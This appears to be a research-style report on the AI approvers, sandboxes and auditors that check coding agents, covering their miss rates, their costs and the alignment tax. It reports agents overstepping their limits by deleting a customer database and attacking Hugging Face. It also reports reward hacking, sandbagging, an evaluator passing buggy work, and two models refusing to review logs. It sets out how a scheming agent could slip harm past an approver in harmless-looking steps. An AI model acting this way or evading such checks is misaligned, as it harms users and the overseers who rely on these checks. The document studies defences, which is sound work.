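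Both companies also use an approver from the same developer as the agent. By default, a Claude Code user who runs the agent on Sonnet 5 gets Sonnet 5 as the approver too. Sharing a developer may not matter much for unintentional mistakes, since pairing models from different developers reduced shared errors only modestly in Gorbett and colleagues' tests. It would matter more if one developer's models shared an aim that the developer didn't intend.

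Even so, a separate approver can help when the agent makes a bad guess, as the PocketOS agent did about a storage volume. By default, Claude Code's approver now blocks an agent from deleting something like a database if the agent didn't create it in that session and the user didn't name it. Under this rule, the approver only has to check whether the user asked for the volume to be deleted, so it doesn't have to guess what the volume contains.

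### Anthropic's error rates

Anthropic tested the approver on three sets of actions. The first was 10,000 tool calls from its employees' ordinary use of Claude Code. The second was 52 overeager actions from real sessions, which an employee had refused or somebody had flagged afterwards. The third was 1,000 artificial attempts to send data where it shouldn't go.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overeager actions let through | Artificial data leaks let through |
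|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Full pipeline | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage lowers the false-denial rate but raises the miss rate, because it can only release actions that the quick filter flagged. It can't catch the actions the filter missed, which have already run. The figures imply that it releases about 95% of the harmless actions it receives and about 11% of the overeager ones.

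Most users would probably accept this tradeoff. In a job with 200 harmless actions, the quick filter alone would block about 17, while the full pipeline would block fewer than one on average. But for commands that could destroy a live database, a company might prefer to skip the reasoning stage and send a person everything the filter flags. A false-denial rate of 8.5% is tolerable if it applies to only a few actions a day.

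The 17% miss rate is about nine of the 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. It could also be higher for overeager actions in general, because the test set contains only actions that somebody noticed, and those that nobody noticed may be harder for an approver to catch too.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the approver recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the agent then overwrites the code's shared history, which the user never mentioned. Anthropic tried changing the approver's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. A more knowledgeable model might not help much either, because the difficulty is deciding how much a vague request permits.

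These rates also describe single attempts, and an agent that keeps trying is more likely to get an action past the approver. An overeager agent will often accept a denial and choose something safer. If it doesn't, the limit of three consecutive denials only returns the decision to the user, who may approve almost everything.

More information did improve the approver. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks testing it with artificial attacks. Anthropic then gave the approver more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. Across all of Apollo's attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the revised approver caught about half of those the original had missed, and missed about 2% of those the original had caught.

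### People given the same commands

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. They did coding work in a test environment, knowing they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, a request to run a clearly dangerous command replaced an ordinary permission request. Nothing dangerous ran even if the tester approved it.

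The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same ones. Anthropic also counted how often the two disagreed, so it is possible to calculate how often both stopped a command, only one did, or neither did.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | **937** | **116** | **1,053** |

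If a company used both auto mode and the testers, and let either one veto a command, 110 dangerous commands would run, compared with 116 under auto mode alone. The testers would add very little because they refused few commands of any kind, and only 5% of the dangerous ones that auto mode missed.

People also became less careful during a session, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's refusal rate stayed the same.

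The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. A developer guarding a live database would probably read more carefully. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which may explain why auto mode missed only 11% of them, compared with 17% of the real overeager actions. And Anthropic was testing its own product. These limitations seem unlikely to reverse such a large difference, but the experiment compares auto mode with inattentive approval. Anthropic says that auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure".

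Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. In May and June 2026, Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged, using a model to grade how much harm each involved. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. The percentages also depend on which sessions were flagged. If the safety systems flagged harmless sessions more readily in auto mode, that alone would lower the auto mode percentage.

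### Would people do better with plans?

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents, but only 3% of individual permission requests. People may therefore be more useful for approving plans than for approving commands. A plan is in ordinary language and arrives before the work starts, while permission requests interrupt the work dozens of times, often for a technical command that is almost always harmless.

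A rejected plan isn't necessarily dangerous. The button for rejecting a plan in Claude Code reads "No, keep planning", and the user then tells the agent what to change. Many rejections probably come from users who want a different feature or a simpler approach.

The two rates also measure different things, because a task may have one plan but many permission requests. If a task involves 16 requests and the user has an independent 3% chance of rejecting each, the chance of at least one rejection is 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or about 39%, the same as the rejection rate for plans. So users could be objecting to about the same share of tasks under either arrangement.

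In Anthropic's experiment, the dangerous command appeared in a permission request, so the results can't show whether testers would have noticed the same step in a plan. There are still good reasons to have a person approve the plan and an AI approver check each command, because the person can notice that the plan is missing a step, while the approver is better able to notice that a command names the wrong database.

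Claude Code offers part of this arrangement, since a user can approve a plan and then have the agent carry it out in auto mode. The approval ends the planning stage but doesn't limit the agent to the steps in the plan, so the agent can then do anything that auto mode permits.

### OpenAI's figures

Trębacz and colleagues give a snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex agents inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without review. The approver allowed 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Under manual approval, all 720 would have interrupted a person.

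The snapshot is better evidence of the approver's convenience than of its safety. Even if all seven denials were mistakes, the approver blocked only about 1% of the requests it reviewed. Judging its safety would require knowing how many of the 713 approved actions were harmful, which OpenAI didn't publish.

OpenAI measured safety on artificial cases instead. The approver denied 90.3% of overeager actions. In three categories of attack, it denied 99.3% of actions caused by planted instructions. That figure fell to 90.2% when OpenAI included other categories, such as destructive deletions, though its researchers often agreed that the additional misses weren't serious enough to block.

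Anthropic's approver missed 17% of real overeager actions but only 5.7% of artificial data leaks, so the 17% figure doesn't show that it is worse than OpenAI's. The way testers produce artificial cases can affect miss rates even more. In AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), the same AI monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the researchers generated them.

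Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test its auto mode and OpenAI's Auto-review against instructions planted by outsiders, using the same 72 scenarios ten times each. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with no approver and 5.83% with Auto-review, a reduction of about 70%. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so the test shows almost nothing about how much auto mode's approver contributed. The difference between the agents themselves mattered more. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these results, which could change its score.

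None of these tests covers scheming, in which a model strategically hides its goals. Trębacz and colleagues say nobody should rely on Auto-review to protect against it. A scheming agent might make a harmful request look harmless, or do its damage inside the sandbox, where the approver doesn't review its actions. They recommend adding other kinds of monitoring, including of the agent's reasoning.

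Anthropic is somewhat more optimistic. It argues that blocking a harmful action works whatever the agent's motive, and that an approver which judges only actions can catch an agent that conceals its reasoning. This is true if the action itself looks harmful, but the approver won't catch a harmful plan made up of individually harmless steps unless it can detect their combined effect. The tests used agents that were overeager or under attack from outside, so the published miss rates don't show how often the approver would catch a capable agent working against the company that deployed it.

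### Fixed rules and a sandbox

Jing tested a system closer to the full three-role design, with fixed rules as the approver and an added auditor. He ran the 313 cases in his benchmark against eight versions of the system. The actions came from a prepared list rather than an AI planner, so the tests measured only the checks.

The hardest cases were 117 harmful actions written in ways that might get past the rules. The table shows how many of them each version allowed.

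| Version | Permitted, of 117 | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 115 | 98.3% |
| Simple text rules | 51 | 43.6% |
| Full rule-based design | 36 | 30.8% |
| Full design with a sandbox | 9 | 7.7% |

The rules stopped most of the attacks, and the sandbox stopped 27 of the 36 that got past them. Jing warns against crediting the sandbox's improvement to the separation of roles. It came from the operating system blocking the executor's access to certain files, whether or not the rules allowed it. Codex relies on a sandbox in a similar way, and its approver's miss rate matters less if the sandbox blocks the worst outcomes.

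The sandbox also caused all of the design's false denials, which occurred at a rate of 11.1%, because its limits were narrower than the rules'. A developer could remove many of these denials by making the two sets of limits match, but widening the sandbox would also restrict harmful actions less.

The 7.7% figure comes from a simulation of the sandbox. Jing later ran 94 of the attacks against the real sandbox and got usable results from 66, of which five (7.6%) took effect. The close match is partly luck, because the simulation had also predicted five successes but not the same five. Jing tested the sandbox's value more reliably by running 88 attacks with and without it. Removing it allowed 45 more to run, and no attack succeeded only when it was present.

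Jing also found that the record could lose entries, so even a very capable auditor could have missed harmful actions. When two processes wrote to the record at the same time, 9.7% of the entries disappeared, and with eight processes, 31% did. He fixed this by making the processes take turns.

### AI auditors

An auditor has some advantages over an approver, since it can read a whole session instead of one action and no agent is waiting for its answer. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) tested how well current models perform as auditors.

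Hall and Thompson used agent logs that METR (2025) had collected and that people had checked for reward hacking and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). The auditors were GPT-5, GPT-5 nano, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Hall and Thompson also tried Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but both refused to review the logs. A company using a model as an approver also has to plan for cases where the model gives no verdict. Claude Code, for example, blocks the action if a safety check stops its approver from giving one.

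The best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging when the false-alarm rate was set at 5%. Catching more meant more false alarms. Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested aren't suitable where catching nearly every case is very important, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is.

Even with a false-alarm rate of 5%, most of an auditor's alarms can be false, because most sessions contain no misbehaviour. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe evasion of monitoring in around 2% of them. Suppose an auditor reads 10,000 sessions, of which 200 contain misbehaviour, and catches 80% of those with a 5% false-alarm rate. It flags 160 bad sessions and 490 harmless ones, so about three quarters of its alarms are false. An investigator can work through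 650 flagged sessions more easily than 10,000, but would miss the 40 bad sessions the auditor didn't flag.

To estimate how common misbehaviour is, nobody has to know which alarms are false. If an auditor flags a share F of all sessions, catches a share c of the bad ones and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless ones, then

**share of bad sessions = (F − f) / (c − f)**

In the example, this gives (0.065 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or the correct 2%. But the estimate is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If that rate were really 6% instead of 5%, the same 650 alarms would imply that only about 0.7% of sessions were bad. Hall and Thompson's more optimistic conclusion therefore holds best where misbehaviour is common, or where people have checked enough harmless sessions to measure the false-alarm rate precisely.

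The auditors are probably less capable than their results on these logs suggest. METR found only 103 natural examples of reward hacking and no severe natural examples of sandbagging. To get more, it instructed a model to sabotage its work and then edited the instruction out of the model's recorded reasoning. METR warns that the resulting sabotage is often obvious, and that good results on these logs are neither sufficient nor necessary for detecting real risks.

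METR also compared auditors that could read the agent's reasoning with auditors that couldn't. Access to the reasoning made little difference for detecting reward hacking, which usually leaves traces in the agent's code. It was essential for detecting sandbagging, because an agent that deliberately does poor work may produce the same output as a less capable one. Auto mode and Auto-review both withhold the agent's private reasoning from the approver, so neither is well suited to detecting sandbagging.

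## What does the extra checking cost?

AI developers charge most business customers by the token, a piece of text slightly shorter than a word, so every plan an approver reads adds to the bill. Checking also slows the work, blocks some of it by mistake, and takes staff and engineers' time. Dividing a job among several models can make the result worse.

### The running cost

Suppose a company already runs one agent and adds an approver. If f is the share of actions that the approver reviews, and c is the cost of one review relative to the average cost of one action, then

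**relative running cost = 1 + f × c**

The 1 represents the original agent's bill. If a review costs as much as an action (c = 1), reviewing every action doubles the bill. In the snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues, the approver reviewed only 7.2% of actions, which would add 7.2% to the bill at c = 1.

The value of c depends mostly on how much the approver reads. Language models keep no memory between calls, so the surrounding software resends the whole record of the job to the agent at every step. Anchan and Sen (2026) measured the effect in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, using a small open model that tracked an account balance through 100 transactions. Each transaction added about 400 tokens, so the finished record was about 40,000 tokens long, but the agent processed 2 million tokens to produce it. An approver that read the full record before every transaction would process roughly another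 2 million.

Most reviews should cost less than that. Providers store text that a model has already processed and charge less when the next request begins with the same text. Anthropic designed the two stages of Claude Code's approver to receive identical text apart from the final instruction, so almost all of the second stage's input is already stored. Suppose the first stage costs 5% as much as an action, and the second costs 40% but handles only 8.5% of actions. The average review then costs 0.05 + 0.085 × 0.40, or about 8% of an action. These costs are invented, because *Auto mode for Claude Code* gives no figures and mentions only a possible "small impact on token consumption, cost, and latency".

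Reviewing an action can also take more work than carrying it out. For example, an approver that runs its own comparison of two databases before allowing a one-line deletion does far more work than the agent that proposed the deletion.

A full three-role design has a separate executor too. If the executor is ordinary software, it adds almost nothing to the bill. If it is a model, it has to read a plan that the planner already had in its own record. Calling this extra cost e, again relative to the original agent's bill, gives

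**relative running cost = 1 + f × c + e**

For example, if the original agent processes 20,000 tokens in an average step and a separate executor must also reread a 2,000-token plan, e is about 0.1.

| Design | f | c | e | Relative running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, no approver | 0 | – | 0 | 1.00 |
| Full-price reviews of 7.2% of actions | 0.072 | 1 | 0 | 1.07 |
| Two-stage reviews of every action | 1 | 0.084 | 0 | 1.08 |
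| Full-price reviews of every action | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.00 |
| The same, with a separate executor | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 2.10 |

A separate executor can save money, which makes e negative. Anchan and Sen also tested a system that started a fresh copy of the model every five transactions and gave it only a short note on the balance and recent entries. Over 100 transactions, it processed 0.2 million tokens instead of 2 million, because no copy had to reread the whole record. The copies all had the same role, but an executor that receives one approved step at a time would save tokens in the same way.

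### Delays, wrong denials and people's time

The agent usually has to wait during a review. If each review takes three seconds, reviewing every action adds 50 minutes to a job of 1,000 actions, while reviewing 7.2% of them adds less than four minutes. Avoiding this delay is one reason Anthropic lets ordinary edits to project files skip the approver.

Waiting for a person takes much longer. Under manual approval, OpenAI's 10,000 actions would have caused 720 interruptions, compared with three under Auto-review. If each one takes two minutes of somebody's time at $60 an hour, manual approval costs $1,440 and Auto-review costs $6 plus the price of the reviews. An approver can therefore save money if it replaces a person, but it is an added cost for a company that previously let its agents run unchecked. The two minutes don't include the time an agent spends waiting for an answer, which may last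 until morning if the request arrives at midnight.

How much a wrong denial matters depends on what the agent can do next. Claude Code's approver blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, so a job with 500 harmless actions has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.996⁵⁰⁰) of at least one wrong denial. If every denial ended the session, most long jobs would fail. Anthropic has the agent look for another way instead, so a wrong denial usually means one retry, and the job gets only about 0.4% longer. If a design blocks whole tasks, as Jing's did with 11.1% of harmless ones, the company has to abandon one harmless task in nine or have somebody do it by hand.

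### Building the system and keeping it working

Engineers have to give each system its own passwords and limits, keep a log that none of the systems can alter, and decide what information passes between them. Anthropic describes even an ordinary sandbox as high-maintenance, because somebody has to configure it for each new capability.

Each handover may also need its own checks. When an agent in Claude Code delegates part of a job to a second agent, the approver reviews the instructions before the second agent receives them. They appear where a user's request normally would, so in a later check they could easily be mistaken for something the user wanted. The approver then reviews everything the second agent did before its results go back, in case something it read misled it. If the approver finds a problem in this second review, it attaches a warning to the results.

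The approver also needs adjusting. In early 2026, an engineer at Anthropic built whole applications with three agents: a planner, a builder and an evaluator that tested the result. At first, the evaluator found real bugs but rated them unimportant and passed the work. The engineer had to read its logs, find the verdicts that seemed wrong and rewrite its instructions several times before the grading was reasonable. Even so, this was much easier than making the builder critical of its own work.

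New models can make this effort obsolete. When the engineer moved from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the builder no longer needed the job divided into short stages. On tasks the builder could now do reliably alone, the evaluator was "unnecessary overhead". Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) says more generally that the software around a model contains assumptions about what the model can't do, and that these go out of date.

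The same reasoning works less well for safety. A more capable builder makes fewer mistakes, so an evaluator has fewer to find. But a planner's greater capability is no evidence that it is aligned. A company that upgrades its planner therefore has to measure the approver's miss rate again before deciding to check less.

Engineering costs mostly don't grow with the number of jobs. If the system costs $200,000 to build and test, that adds $200 to each of 1,000 jobs but only 20 cents to each of a million. A small company may therefore spend more on engineering than on tokens.

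### Using models from rival developers

A company that uses a planner and an approver from rival developers needs a contract with each, covering terms such as how long the developer keeps the company's data and whether it may train models on that data. The approver has to see the plan and often the evidence behind it, so customer records or unreleased code may go to a second outside company. A bank or hospital would have to check that its obligations allow this.

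The approver also loses the discount on stored text, because one developer's model can't reuse text that another developer's model has processed. When either developer upgrades its model, the pair needs retesting. If the approver's service goes down, work stops, since a safe design treats a missing answer as a refusal. If each service is available 99.9% of the time and their failures are independent, both are available only 99.8% of the time, which doubles the expected downtime from about 43 minutes a month to 86.

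The company could keep its data in-house by running an open-weight model (one that anybody can download) on its own computers, but it would have to pay for the hardware and might get a less capable approver.

The expense of extra checking is hard to justify if it only catches ordinary mistakes, given the small benefit that Gorbett and colleagues measured. It may be worthwhile as protection against an unintended goal shared by one developer's models, but nobody has measured how much protection it gives.

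### What several agents cost in experiments

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four ways of organising several agents, using 260 combinations of model, design and type of task. They gave every design the same total reasoning budget. Their "centralised" design is the closest to a three-role one. In it, an orchestrator assigns parts of the job to other agents and checks their results before combining them.

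The centralised design took an average of 27.7 turns per task, 285% more than the single agent's 7.2. The increase ranged from 58% for agents that never communicated to 515% for agents that both reported to an orchestrator and talked to one another. Turns don't convert directly into money, because some are much longer than others. Kim, Gu and colleagues also calculate that the centralised design achieved about a third as many successes per token as the single agent. That is hard to reconcile with equal reasoning budgets unless messages between the agents account for the difference.

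Despite this extra activity, the centralised design succeeded about as often overall, 46.3% of the time compared with 46.6%. Results varied widely between tasks.

| Type of task | One agent | Centralised design | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | +0.2% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3.1% |
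| Command-line work | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19.2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50.3% |

Financial analysis splits easily into separate tasks. One agent could read the news about a merger while another read the company's official filings and a third assessed the effect on its operations. In the Minecraft tasks, however, each step depended on the one before. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted it. The centralised design assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third to do the only necessary work. Because the token budget was fixed, discussion between the agents left them fewer tokens than they needed for reasoning.

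The study's best-supported finding is that extra agents tended to stop helping once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. The study tested models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the same threshold applies to the stronger models of late 2026, extra agents would fail to improve performance on many more tasks. The results for software and command-line work are less certain, because the study tested each combination of model and design on only 20 tasks of each type.

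None of these tasks measured harm. A company might reasonably accept a 3% drop in completed software fixes in return for fewer destroyed databases. A 50% drop would be much harder to accept, and the Minecraft result suggests that a drop that large can be expected in work where the planner has to react to the result of every step.

Adding more agents raises the cost faster than their number if they all talk to one another. Kim, Gu and colleagues fitted the number of turns, T, to the number of agents, n:

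**T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724**

One formula predicts about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten, although it was fitted to averages over very different designs. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a related pattern in teams of software agents, where tokens used per agent fell at first as the team grew, then levelled off and rose, while the team's total kept increasing. Approvers that each have a veto avoid most of this coordination overhead because they don't need to confer, so three of them cost about three times as much as one.

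In the most expensive comparison, Anthropic gave a planner, builder and evaluator a one-sentence request for a program for making video games. A single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, while the three agents took six hours and cost $200, according to Nextpoint's summary of the experiment. The single agent's game didn't respond to the controls, while the three agents' game was playable despite flaws, including a wall too high to jump over.

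Checking accounts for only part of that 22-fold difference. The planner turned the request into a list of 16 features, so the three agents were building a much larger program. Each design was run only once, and the engineer who built the system judged the results. In a later run with Opus 4.6, the evaluator tested a music program only after the builder had finished a full version. The job took about four hours, more than two of them spent by the builder, and cost $124. The evaluator still caught missing features, such as a record button that didn't record.

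### What handovers lose

A second agent knows only what the first one passes on. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, use a theorem from information theory to show why this can't help by itself. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the first agent knows, and M the message it writes from C. The theorem, called the data processing inequality, states that

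**I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)**

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. The reason is simple. An agent that has C could write the message M itself and then do whatever the second agent would have done with it. It can therefore always do at least as well as the second agent, and may do better by using something that M left out.

Tran and Kiela gave one agent and five multi-agent designs the same number of reasoning tokens to answer questions that require linking several facts. The single agent matched or beat the others except at the lowest limit, 100 tokens, which barely allowed any reasoning. With 500 tokens, the single agent was right 39.0% of the time on average, compared with 37.6% for a planner that passed steps along a chain of workers.

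The theorem assumes that the second agent has no other source of information, so it doesn't apply to an approver that looks up which systems still use the old database. It also concerns the best answer an agent could give, but a misaligned planner may know the right answer and propose something else.

Real agents also make poor use of long records, so a handover can be worthwhile. In Anchan and Sen's experiment, the single agent got 2.7% of transactions wrong when its record was under 2,000 tokens, and 71% when it was over 36,000. The system that handed over to a fresh copy every five transactions reached the right final balance more often than the single agent at every length they tried.

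| Transactions | One agent | Fresh copy every five transactions |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |

Their model of this tradeoff gives a simple rule for when dividing a job improves accuracy. Suppose that each step adds k tokens to the record, each token in the record raises the chance of an error by λ, and each handover raises it by h and requires a note of s tokens. For simplicity, suppose also that a fresh agent handles every step. At step t, the single agent carries k(t − 1) − s more tokens than a fresh agent would. Over a job of L steps, leaving out the first, this averages kL/2 − s. Dividing the job helps when the errors this extra text causes outweigh those caused by the handover, so when λ(kL/2 − s) > h, or

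**L > 2(h + λs) / (λk)**

Anchan and Sen give illustrative values of k = 400, s = 300, λ = 0.000005 and h = 0.02, with which dividing the job becomes worthwhile at 22 steps. For their actual system, they predicted a threshold of about 10. A stronger model that handles long records better has a smaller λ, so the threshold would be higher.

An error in the handover note can also cause errors in later work. Some transactions were fees charged as a percentage of the balance. The divided system got only 3 of 55 late fees wrong when it had the previous balance right, but 283 of 340 when it had the previous balance wrong, even where its arithmetic was correct. Similarly, following a plan carefully doesn't help an executor if the plan has the wrong database name.

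In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) studied handovers between models of different strength in 58,000 runs of coding tasks. When a stronger model took over a weaker one's unfinished work, along with the full record, it closed less than half of the gap in success rate between the two. Claude Haiku 4.5 handing over to the stronger Opus 4.7 solved 69.2% of tasks at $1.61 each, while Opus alone solved 79.2% at $0.72. Discarding Haiku's work and restarting with Opus cost $0.90, including the discarded work. Much of the extra cost of a handover probably came from reading the record, since replacing it with a summary by Haiku cut the cost to $0.75. If a cheap executor gets stuck, it may be better for a stronger model to restart that step than to continue from the executor's record.

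The opposite handover, from a strong model to a cheap one, is closer to a three-role design with a strong planner. When Opus started the work and Haiku finished it, they solved 65.6% of tasks at $0.51 each. On the same tasks, Haiku alone solved 54.6% at $0.41, and Opus alone solved 75.8% at $0.85. When Haiku received only the edited files, without the record of how Opus had produced them, the success rate fell to 60.9%. For a pair of GPT-5.6 models, removing the record lowered the success rate from 81.0% to 75.4%.

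The planner's reasoning therefore seems to help a model that has to finish the work. A company could give that reasoning to the executor and still withhold it from the approver, as Anthropic and Fokou do. This is safe only if bound approvals limit what the executor can do. Otherwise, a misaligned planner could persuade the executor to go beyond the plan.

Models trained separately may also work together badly. If a developer trains a planner and an executor as a pair, the planner can learn how much detail the executor needs, and the executor can learn how to interpret the planner's instructions, such as "copy the records". Models from two companies have not had this training. The planner may also lack information it needs for the plan. For example, a planner with no access to the database has to request the accepted date formats, wait for the answer and revise the plan, whereas a single agent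 would check the formats itself.

There is little evidence on this. Kim, Gu and colleagues tested 13 mixed teams on web research, some with models from different developers. Mixed teams with an orchestrator scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams made up entirely of the stronger model, while mixed teams without one scored 2 points higher. The weaker models in the orchestrated teams could explain much of the 12.6-point gap, and the experiment included no teams whose models had been trained together.

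### The cost of checking afterwards

A company could avoid delaying its agents by checking their work later, but this can be expensive after a serious incident. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 in AI model credits, which OpenAI provided for free, to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. That is about $300 for each of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, although the total also covered experiments and the analysis of the agents' messages. Hall and Thompson note that many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and that OpenAI raised the investigators' limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

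The bill leaves out the investigators' own time, including six days at OpenAI. If an approver's review cost one cent, the same money would pay for 40 million reviews. Prevention would not necessarily have been cheaper, because an approver might have missed the attack and the company would still have needed an investigation.

Routine audits should cost far less per session. An auditor can read a finished record once, while the agent that produced it had to reread it at every step. For the account with 100 transactions, reading the 40,000-token record once would take about 2% of the tokens the single agent processed. The saving in money would be smaller, because rereading stored text costs less per token than reading new text.

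### Safety classifiers have become cheaper

The clearest evidence that checking can become cheaper comes from classifiers that screen conversations for dangerous content, such as help with making chemical weapons. Anthropic's prototype used a lot of computing power and refused too many harmless requests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced an improved version, which still raised computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate on harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), these increases made it less practical to deploy.

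Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the successor needs about 1% extra compute and refused 0.05% of harmless requests during a month of real use with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the formula, f is 1 for both versions because they screen every conversation, so f × c fell from 0.237 to about 0.01 in roughly a year. Anthropic also found the newer version better at stopping harmful requests, so the drop in compute didn't come from weaker protection.

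Most of the saving came from doing less work on ordinary conversations. A probe, which reads the model's internal activity, screens every conversation. This adds very little computation because the model already produces that activity to write its answer. Only conversations that the probe flags go on to a larger classifier, which can overrule the probe, so the system can tolerate many false alarms from the probe.

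The savings may be smaller for an approver that judges actions. A classifier can judge a request for weapon designs from the text alone, but judging a deletion may require checking what the database contains. The probe, the cheapest part of the new system, also needs access to the model's internal activity, which developers of closed models don't normally give to outsiders. So a company that uses a rival developer's model as its approver usually couldn't use the probe.

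## Does the cost keep developers from adopting these designs?

AI researchers call the extra cost of making an AI system safe the alignment tax. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* counts developers' time, computing power and lost performance as well as money, all compared with an unaligned alternative. Nobody would have a reason to deploy the unaligned system if the tax were zero, but if aligning a system made it useless, people would have to choose between an unaligned system and none.

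Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the term to a 2019 talk by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who credited Yudkowsky with it. A 2017 article by Yudkowsky, listed in the EA Forum's *alignment tax*, argued that aligning an advanced AI would add significantly to its development time. Christiano described two ways to deal with the tax. Companies and governments can be willing to accept it, or researchers can reduce it until developers are willing. The drop in the safety classifiers' computing overhead from 23.7% to about 1% is an example of the second.

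A three-role design guards against misalignment without aligning any of its models. Developers deciding whether to adopt one therefore weigh its cost as an expense of guarding against misalignment.

### Why the cost might deter developers

The developer pays the whole cost of an approver but receives only part of the benefit. Suppose an approver costs $1 million a year and prevents $3 million of expected harm. If the developer would have borne only 20% of that harm, the approver saves it $600,000, and the developer is better off without it. In general, an approver pays for itself only if

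**s × B > C**

where B is the harm it prevents, s is the share of that harm the developer would have borne, and C is the cost. In this example, s would have to be more than a third.

The value of s depends on who is harmed. When an agent deletes a customer's database, as happened to PocketOS, the customer has a strong reason to pay for an approver and may leave a supplier that doesn't offer one. But when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the victim had no say in how OpenAI ran its evaluation. For very large disasters, s must be small, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. A developer worth $100 billion can bear at most a tenth of $1 trillion in harm.

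Competition makes this worse. If one developer pays full price to review every action and its rival reviews none, the first may have to charge twice as much. Customers can compare price and speed in an afternoon, but they might need years to notice a difference in the rate of rare disasters. Both developers might prefer every developer to use approvers, yet either could win customers by dropping its own. OpenAI's researchers raised a similar concern about training methods in 2022, writing that an alignment tax encourages people to use less aligned but more capable models.

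### Do undivided agents win anyway?

The pseudonymous writer Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that AI systems that act on their own will outcompete systems that only advise. He is arguing against "tool AI", which Karnofsky proposed in 2011. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one, and leaves the driver to decide whether to take it.

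Gwern argues, in part, that waiting for human approval limits how fast a system can run. If waiting takes up a share w of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the whole job at most 1/w times as fast, a rule known in computer engineering as Amdahl's law. For example, if a person accounts for half the delay in an automated trading system, speeding up the rest can at most double the system's speed. A company therefore gains more from removing the person as the AI gets better.

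An AI approver is much less of a bottleneck than a human one. If an action takes 27 seconds and its review takes three, reviews take up a tenth of the time. If a new agent performs the action in three seconds, that share rises to half, but the approver can probably use a faster model too. The speed argument is therefore strong against designs in which a person approves every step, including Drexler's if people have to make many of the choices, and fairly weak against designs with an AI approver.

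Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can act can choose what to learn from. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human players. It became superhuman only after playing against itself, which let it explore positions that never appeared in the human games. Gwern adds a short proof that an agent can always match a tool. An agent can choose to only answer questions, so it can do whatever a tool can, and it can do better when acting helps. He notes that the proof assumes the agent has learned when acting doesn't help.

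One objection is that language models get much of their ability from predicting fixed text, which involves no action. Another, which seems more important for three-role designs, is that a planner can learn by acting during training, or on a test copy of a database, and still have no power over the live one. It does lose the chance to react immediately to each result, and that can hurt performance, as the halved success rate in Minecraft showed. Gwern's proof also compares only performance and leaves out the additional harm an agent can do because it can do everything a tool can and more.

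Gwern accepts that regulation, fear of rare disasters and worries about many systems failing together could slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but he expects the pressure to adopt them to persist.

### Second opinions from a rival's model

Drexler replies that developers will want much of the division anyway because it improves their results. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he concludes that the approach "can pass the test of practicality and potentially widespread adoption". If he is right, the tax on those parts of the design could be zero or negative.

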